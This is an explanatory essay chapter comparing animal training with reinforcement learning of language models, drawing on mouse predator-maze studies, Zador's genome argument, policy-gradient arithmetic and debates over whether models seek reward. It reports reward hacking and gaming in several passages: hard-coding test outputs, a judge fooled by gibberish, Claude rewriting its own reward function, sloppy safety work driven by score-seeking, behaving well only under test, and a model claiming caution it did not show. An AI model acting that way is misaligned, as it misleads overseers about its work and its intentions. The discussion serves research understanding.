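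### A language model in the maze

Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT-4o, a language model from 2024, control the simulated mouse. At each step it received a picture of the arena and a written description of the task, and replied with a move and a one-line explanation. It dodged when it saw the robot, but like the RL agents it entered the arena without waiting, even while writing that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal".

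The researchers suggest that language models may lack something like anxiety or fear in their picture of the world. The evidence for this is thin. They ran fewer trials because of the cost and reported no success rate. They instructed the model to reach the goal while avoiding the predator, but did not specify how bad capture would be compared with a delay. The sample answer in the prompt also described moving towards the goal. The model's behaviour does show that when a model writes that it intends to be careful, this is poor evidence that it will act carefully.

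### Does the resemblance explain the mouse?

The rise in overlap from 20.9% to 86.1% is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts only which places both the mice and the agents visited, not how often or in what order. The mice visited 77% of the arena, so an agent that visited all of it would score at least 77% on any of the usual measures of overlap. The researchers also combined the runs of two modified agents, one for each value of c, which may have increased the variety of routes.

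The agent's waiting is a closer match to the mice's behaviour, but the researchers had looked for a method that would produce it. They first tried penalising surprising situations, which did not make the agent wait. They also chose the best-performing version of each agent, and report that the cautious behaviour appeared only with particular settings. They present the result as a proof of concept.

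Even a perfect match would leave open why the mice were cautious. Imagine that a mouse can stay put, which is worth 0, or make a trip that brings a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and a loss of 5 otherwise. The trip is worth 0.4 on average, so the mouse should go. There are at least three ways to make it stay:

| Source of caution | Value of the trip |
|---|---|
| The mouse expects danger twice as often as it occurs | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 |
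| The mouse considers only the worse half of the possible outcomes | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 |
| The mouse dislikes the danger more, as a loss of 11 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2 |

Shen and Dayan (2025) encountered this problem with real data in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. They modelled 26 mice that were free to explore an unfamiliar but harmless object. At first, all the mice approached it cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Seventeen later became more confident, but nine never did. In the model, each mouse starts with an expectation of danger that it revises with experience, and it may also give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A timid mouse leaves so soon that it never learns that longer visits are safe.

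The model reproduced much of the variation between the mice, so RL can account for caution without an enormous penalty. But Shen and Dayan could not tell a pessimistic expectation from an aversion to risk, because more of one could make up for less of the other. The model fitted the behaviour equally well when the mice differed only in expectation, but not when they differed only in risk aversion. Longer experiments might separate the two, because enough safe visits should correct a mistaken expectation but not necessarily an aversion to risk.

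A better test would be to change the task without retuning the modified agent. Lai and colleagues already have mouse data suitable for this test. When they took the robot away, the mice made about twice as many runs per session, paused less at the entrance, and went back to two main routes, along the north and south walls. An agent whose caution depends on the robot should instead cut through the middle once the robot has gone. If it did, that would suggest the mice's wall-following has a different cause from the agent's.

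All eight mice that Lai and colleagues studied also seemed to bait the robot. A mouse would show itself, retreat towards the entrance until the robot came close, and then run around it to the water. This may have been a plan, or the mouse may have frozen in fear and then fled. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not reproduce this pattern.

### What the mice brought with them

The mice had to learn to fear the robot. In a pilot study with two mice, Lai and colleagues switched off the air puff, and the mice sometimes climbed onto the robot and rode on it. Their median distance from the robot was 25.5 cm with the puff off and 93 cm with it on. The mice may have inherited a dislike of the puff, a readiness to learn from it and a set of ways to respond, like the defence reactions that Bolles described in rats.

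*The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that responses to predators can be inherited. The researchers showed laboratory-born mice of two closely related deer mouse species a dark disc that expanded overhead, like a bird diving at them. In the species that lives in dense vegetation, 21 of 28 mice ran. In the species that lives in open fields, 6 of 26 ran and most of the others froze. The midbrain region that first processes such a sight responded similarly in both species. When the researchers used light to activate neurons in another midbrain region, the dense-vegetation species sped up but the open-field species did not. The two species therefore seem to have inherited different thresholds for running away.

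An artificial agent can also do well in the arena if its designers give it enough knowledge at the start. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) gave a planning program a map of the obstacles and a model of the robot's behaviour. The program considered about 1,000 possible courses of action before each move and did no trial-and-error learning. It escaped the real robot about as often as two mice, which had done so on 86% of 230 runs. Like Fanselow, Espinosa and colleagues argue that prey cannot safely learn about predators by trial and error. But the mice in the arena survived every mistake and had days to learn how the robot behaved.

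The gap that Han and colleagues found between the mice and the agent is weak evidence against the claim that mice learn by an RL algorithm, because the two started with different policies and expectations. It is better evidence against the claim that training an AI resembles training an animal, at least when the AI starts with random settings, because the same task, with rewards meant to be equivalent, led to quite different behaviour.

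### Zador's argument from the genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks such differences in starting point are typical. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Colts walk within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

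The genome cannot contain a complete wiring diagram for a large brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and at 2 bits each it holds 6 × 10⁹ bits. The full list would need about 600,000 times as many bits, which Zador rounds to six orders of magnitude.

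He concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. In his view, evolution resembles a very slow reinforcement algorithm in which the reward is the number of offspring. Training an artificial network from random settings must therefore achieve what evolution and an animal's own learning achieve together.

The main reply is that animals may have much better learning algorithms than any we have discovered. Zador cites the neural network pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who think that brains learn mostly by finding patterns in what they sense, without labels or rewards. A child takes in an enormous amount of sensory data in its first year. Zador accepts that this may be part of the answer, but he doubts that any algorithm could teach a colt to walk in a few hours. He also agrees that learning is essential when the environment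 changes quickly, and that innate and learned abilities work together. For example, rats are born with a tendency to form mental maps, but must learn the map of each new place.

The size of the genome does not settle this dispute, because a limit on how much behaviour can be innate could equally support the view that animals learn most of what they know. The evidence for innate behaviour comes from the examples of the colts, spiders and burrows, while the calculation is about the form that inherited knowledge must take.

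Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small set of rules can produce a complex ability. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they trained a small "genome" network to generate the roughly 600,000 connections of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. The small network had 322 times fewer settings than the larger one. The network it generated got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. A human genome would need far more compression than this.

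The inherited wiring did not help the digit network learn to recognise clothes. In a larger network that sorted photographs, inherited wiring gave a head start but did not speed up learning afterwards. But inheriting only the early layers from the photograph task helped a network learn to read house numbers. This last result is closer to what the mice needed, since evolution could not have prepared them for this particular robot but may have prepared them to learn about it quickly.

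## Training dogs and training language models

The agent in the predator maze began its training with random settings, which may be one reason it behaved differently from the mice. Language models begin RL much better prepared. In an earlier stage called pretraining, they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, so they can already write, calculate and explain how to train a dog. People still often compare the RL that follows to dog training.

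*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) argues that the usual comparison between training dogs and training AI misdescribes how RL works. In that comparison, an owner says "sit" and gives the dog a biscuit when it sits. The dog likes biscuits, so it learns to sit to get more of them. Developers supposedly do the same with an AI, giving it "reward" for things they like until it does those things to get more reward. On this view, a model that wanted approval would learn to deceive people, because they sometimes approve of answers they would reject if they knew more. Ringer initially accepted this argument.

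### What reward does to a language model

In the simplest method, called policy gradient, training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question. It builds each one from tokens (words or parts of words), picking each token at random according to the probabilities it has learned.
2. A reward function gives each answer a number. It may compare a mathematical result with the correct one, run a program to see whether it works, or use a second model that predicts what human raters would prefer.
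3. The computer works out how a small change to each of the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, would alter the probability of each answer. It then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A model with only two possible answers, A and B, is enough to show the arithmetic. It holds a strength for each answer, a and b, and turns them into probabilities:

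P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose that a is 0 and b is 1.386, so the better answer, A, has a probability of 0.2. The model happens to write A and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the strengths change like this:

a becomes a + reward × (1 − P(A)) = 0 + 0.8 = 0.8

b becomes b − reward × P(B) = 1.386 − 0.8 = 0.586

The probability of A rises to about 0.55, and a second success would raise it to about 0.75. Real training takes much smaller steps. If the model had written B and earned 0, neither strength would have changed. Training never reinforces an answer that the model never writes, even a good one.

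Developers often take the rewards for a group of answers and subtract the average from each, so that below-average answers become less likely. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and succeeds 3 times, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.03, so each success counts as +0.97 and each failure as −0.03. If all 100 attempts fail, the average is 0, every attempt counts as 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

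Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called this kind of learning "terrible" in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy* in October 2025. A single reward at the end of a successful attempt makes every token in it more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would think about which parts went well. A temporal-difference learner can correct itself during the attempt, but the basic policy-gradient method, like Thorndike's law of effect, involves no prediction of reward.

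### Biscuits or selective breeding

Ringer points out that the model never receives the reward. The computer calculates it after the model has finished its answers and uses it only to change the weights. If the model were conscious, it would repeatedly wake with no memories, act, and fall unconscious, each time waking slightly more inclined to do certain things. Ringer therefore compares RL to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, without any dog being given a biscuit as a reward.

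This way of thinking makes some failures less surprising. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so training could have produced either behavior.

Several readers objected to the breeding comparison. A breeder does not need to know how a dog's genes affect sitting, whereas the computer calculates how each weight affects the answers and adjusts it accordingly. It also changes one network gradually instead of picking the best of a hundred. One reader suggested a closer comparison, in which a surgeon watches a single dog's brain, alters it to make sitting more likely, wipes the dog's memory and tries again.

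Another reader defended the comparison between a dog's biscuit and a model's reward. The biscuit goes into the dog's stomach, and the brain gets only signals from the mouth and nose, which change its connections much as a reward changes a model's weights. The CoinRun result doesn't rule out reward acting as an incentive either. If a dog gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the answer to a sum, and the answer is always 6, it will learn only to step on the 6, even though it wants the biscuit.

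These objections are fair, but they don't refute Ringer's main point. Policy-gradient training works even if the model has no information about the reward. Some animal behaviour depends on such information, as the experiments on salt and devaluation showed. But Ringer's description applies only to the simplest RL. Many systems include a part that learns to predict reward, and a few take the desired reward as an input.

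### Do trained models want reward?

Ringer was restating an argument the AI researcher Alex Turner had made earlier in 2022, that agents trained by these methods do not generally try to maximise reward. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the button strengthens that processing. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons and neglect the rubbish. Similarly, people can avoid a drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding.

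Selecting for high reward need not produce a model that aims at reward. Turner notes that evolution selected for leaving descendants without producing animals that aim to leave them. Critics answered that human brains contain much besides RL, so people are weak evidence about AI. They also noted that the reward and the task rarely match exactly. If people do the scoring, a model that works out which answer they will like best can nearly always score slightly higher than one that simply tries to help, and training will favour it. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives another reason why training would favour such a model. An aim that is useful in every task gets reinforced in every task, whereas an interest in tidy code gets reinforced only when the model is writing code.

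Models do exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Karpathy describes a case in which one language model judged another's solutions to math problems. The rewards suddenly jumped to the maximum because the judge was giving perfect scores to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh". This can happen without any desire for reward. If a model writes nonsense by chance and the judge scores it highly, training makes the nonsense more common, whether or not the model has any information about the judge.

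Cheating by more capable models is harder to interpret. Some models, when asked to write a program that passes certain tests, write one that just prints the expected results. Turner found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, often cut corners, but thinks it was finding unintended solutions to tasks rather than pursuing the reward number for its own sake. In an experiment that Turner cites, Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude rewrote it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. But a model could leave the reward function alone and still choose every answer in order to score well. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) reports various signs of such motives. It gives the example of an AI that mostly wants to help but does sloppy safety work because of its drive to score well, and describes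 the current situation as somewhat similar.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it seeks reward. When a model writes about getting a higher reward, the phrase may just mean doing well, or may repeat what its training text said about AIs. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because pretraining teaches a model what reward is, along with the stereotype of the AI that chases it, before RL begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore come before a success, and the success can strengthen those thoughts. The treat analogy may turn out to be true of some models, but that would be because of what they had learned and would not follow from how RL works.

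To test whether a model seeks reward, researchers could run something like the devaluation experiments on rats, letting the model choose between finishing a task for no reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. Turner would count a model as seeking reward if it took the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task and tried to influence the reward signal itself, provided nobody had told it or specifically trained it to do so.

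### Advice from a trainer of rats and mice

At Turner's suggestion, a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience training rats and mice wrote *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a list of methods that AI developers might borrow. The neuroscientist does not work on AI and presents the methods as ideas to test. In *a primer on operant conditioning*, the same neuroscientist explains that training works if the cue reliably predicts the outcome, and the animal wants the outcome and connects it with its own action. Developers who use policy gradients do not have to find a reward that motivates the model, because the update works regardless. They still need to score answers consistently and have a way to credit the right part of an answer.

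The neuroscientist's favourite idea, which still needs an experimental test, is to start rewarding good behaviour as soon as a model shows any and continue throughout pretraining. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations quickly and reliably, while adults learn them slowly and often fail. The neuroscientist suspects that young mammals learn easily because evolution made their brains more changeable while they depend on their parents. If so, the advantage may not carry over to models, which have no such period unless developers create one, for instance by lowering the learning rate over time. One of Ringer's readers also pointed out that a model produces gibberish early in pretraining, so nobody can judge which outputs are better.

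Another method is to mark the right moment. A dog trainer uses a clicker at the instant the dog does the right thing, so the dog knows what earned the treat that arrives seconds later. The neuroscientist uses beeps with rats and finds that, as long as the beeps are reliable, the food can become intermittent and gradually rarer. The equivalent for a language model would be to score each step of its reasoning, but for a different reason. A click bridges a delay, whereas the computer keeps a full record of the answer and can reward any token in it later. The difficulty is deciding which tokens deserve the reward. Developers have tried to automate this by using language models as judges, but Karpathy says this works for perhaps 10 or 20 training steps, not 100 or 1,000, before the model learns to get high scores it doesn't deserve.

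After a mistake, the neuroscientist shows a rat which door the food was behind and immediately repeats the same trial. A developer could similarly take a model back to the point just before its reasoning went wrong and let it try again. Because both attempts share the same beginning, any difference in their scores must come from what followed. A human trainer could also pick a better continuation from the model's ten most likely alternatives. This would suit policy-gradient training well, which needs a good answer that the model already has some chance of writing.

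The advice on generalization carries over most directly. A dog that has learned to sit during a class in a park may not sit at home, because it can't tell whether the word, the park or the trainer was the cue. Trainers therefore vary the place, the people and the distractions. CoinRun's designers would have needed to vary the position of the coin for the same reason. A model may also behave well only when it recognizes a test, and the neuroscientist recommends training in varied and realistic settings to prevent this. Animals can also generalize too widely. A bird that gets sick from a monarch butterfly may avoid all insects. The remedy is to train on similar cues that call for different responses, before the first response becomes so habitual that the animal never tries another. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions about chemistry may need to practise answering harmless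 ones while it still sometimes answers them.

### Hunger, satiety and extinction

Much of the skill in training animals is managing their needs. In the neuroscientist's primer, a hungry bird values being hungry at −1 and being full at +1, so eating is worth the effort, but a bird that is already full has nothing to gain from it. In the two-answer model, a reward of 1 has the same effect whether it is the first that day or the millionth. A designer could make the reward shrink as the total grew, but this would not reflect any need of the model's.

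Redwood Research nevertheless proposes something like feeding the dog first. Hunger makes a dog more obedient only if obeying is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, hunger makes it less obedient. Developers may soon ask AIs to do safety research that people cannot fully check, which is like working out of the trainer's sight. If an AI wanted high scores, developers could promise it nearly the maximum score on every task unless they caught it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work, so that it would have less to gain from cheating.

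The proposal assumes that the AI wants reward, which is disputed. It also differs from real satiety, because food changes a dog's body whatever the dog believes about the future, while the AI would have to know about the promise and trust it. In two test conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one and declined to choose in the other, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. Redwood Research also warns that once the AI's wish for reward was satisfied, it might make less effort, or more dangerous aims might take over.

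Extinction is a constant problem for animal trainers. A puppy that has learned not to jump up at people will start again if nobody enforces the rule at home. A single large reward for bad behaviour, such as a stolen Thanksgiving turkey, can undo years of training. The neuroscientist assumed that language models faced the same danger because their weights kept changing after release in response to each user's feedback. Readers explained that this was not common practice, and the neuroscientist corrected the article. A model can still adapt within a conversation, but its weights usually stay the same, so its training does not fade when rewards stop.

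Removing the reward causes extinction under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it would not necessarily do so in a language model, even if training continued. In the two-answer model, a reward of 0 changes nothing, so A would keep its probability of 0.55 indefinitely. Subtracting the group's average reward makes no difference if every answer earns 0. A method that subtracts a learned prediction of reward would show something like extinction, because a reward of 0 would be lower than the prediction.

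A closer counterpart to the stolen turkey is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training on other material can overwrite what a model learned before. For models that do keep learning after release, the neuroscientist suggests making each weight the sum of a fixed part, a part that changes and fades quickly, and a part that changes and fades slowly. The model could then adjust to a user without losing its original training, like a dog that learns it can steal food at one barbecue but still leaves the dinner table alone.

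### Learning like a squirrel

Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, thinks language models are too unlike animals to be a good starting point. He argued this in *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025. An animal acts, sees what happens and learns from that throughout its life. A language model in pretraining learns what a person would write in a given situation. It doesn't find out what would happen if it acted, and it has no goal that could make one action better than another. Patel suggested that pretraining might still provide useful initial knowledge for RL to build on. Sutton replied that initial knowledge has to be about something the learner can check, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say.

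Sutton also claims that animals do not learn from examples of correct behaviour. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and squirrels learn without going to school. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that people in the Arctic can't work out on their own how to hunt and prepare a seal, and must copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

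Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agrees that animals almost never learn by having someone else dictate their actions. The nearest case he can think of is holding a child's hand to guide a spoon. Animal trainers sometimes do something similar. The neuroscientist describes pushing a puppy's rear to the ground while saying "sit". Animals can also learn by watching. The laboratory monkeys learned to fear snakes this way, though nobody gave them a correct movement to copy.

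Karpathy mainly disagrees about where animals start. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to begin with random twitches, like an untrained RL agent. Evolution has already prepared its brain, and much of what looks like learning is maturation. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on the internet instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining supplies behaviours that reward can then select from, as instinct does in animal training. He calls the resulting models ghosts because they imitate human documents and lack an animal's history, though further training may make them more like animals.

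Patel pointed out a weakness in this parallel when he interviewed Karpathy. As Zador had argued, the genome is far too small to list the connections in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning more than a store of knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, because a model picks up facts and also learns how to learn from examples in its prompt. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep that ability.

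Sutton's objection is strongest against pretraining alone. Once RL begins, the model has the kind of goal he asks for, since a solution to a mathematical problem is either right or wrong. He accepts this for mathematics but thinks a learner can discover the consequences of acting in the physical world only by acting. Karpathy is right that no animal begins from nothing, so the success of squirrels is not evidence that a learner could succeed that way. But a language model starts with ways of writing that people developed for their own needs, whereas a zebra inherits ways to use its own body and meet its own needs. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and considers catastrophic forgetting entirely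 curable.

### Does RL add abilities?

If pretraining resembles instinct, RL might only bring out what pretraining has already supplied. Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times and counting the problems it solves at least once, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on problems whose answers a program could check. RL often made models more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models, which had not had RL, did as well or better.

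An invented example shows how both can be true. Half of the problems are easy for the base model and half are hard:

| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the model has lost solutions it used to find occasionally. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time did not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. They suggested that the models explored too little of the vast range of possible text, or needed to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new experience, which is close to Sutton's complaint.

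Bringing out a rare ability is still valuable, because a solution that appears once in 50 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. The mice that licked indiscriminately while the spout was present also knew more than their performance suggested. But researchers need to check that the reward caused the improvement. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes work by Shao and colleagues that attributes some gains to habits from pretraining, such as reasoning in computer code, rather than to anything the model learned from the reward. Researchers can test for this with a control group that receives random rewards, much as removing the observer showed why some of the cats were rubbing the pole.

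Other researchers report that RL can go further. The survey cites Liu and colleagues, who trained models for much longer, periodically resetting the policy, and found strategies that were absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limit to problems on which every attempt fails, leaving no success to reinforce. A curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, can help. Animal trainers overcome the same obstacle by shaping. The wheel task, for example, began with strong stripes and small turns.

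Suppose a problem requires two steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so a batch of 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of including a success. If easier problems first teach the model to get each step right half of the time, it will solve the problem on a quarter of its attempts, and RL will have many successes to reinforce. The title of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) is therefore true of a single update, but over a whole course of training the model can learn to solve problems it almost never solved at first, because success on one problem can change how it approaches another.

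Whether the model in this example has gained a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. A researcher who gave the base model 256 attempts would almost certainly conclude that it could not solve the problem, but would almost certainly find a solution with 50,000. The subtitle of *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach", allows for occasional extensions of what a model can do. A stricter test would use problems that the base model fails even with a very large number of attempts, and would check the reasoning as well as the result, since a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right by luck.
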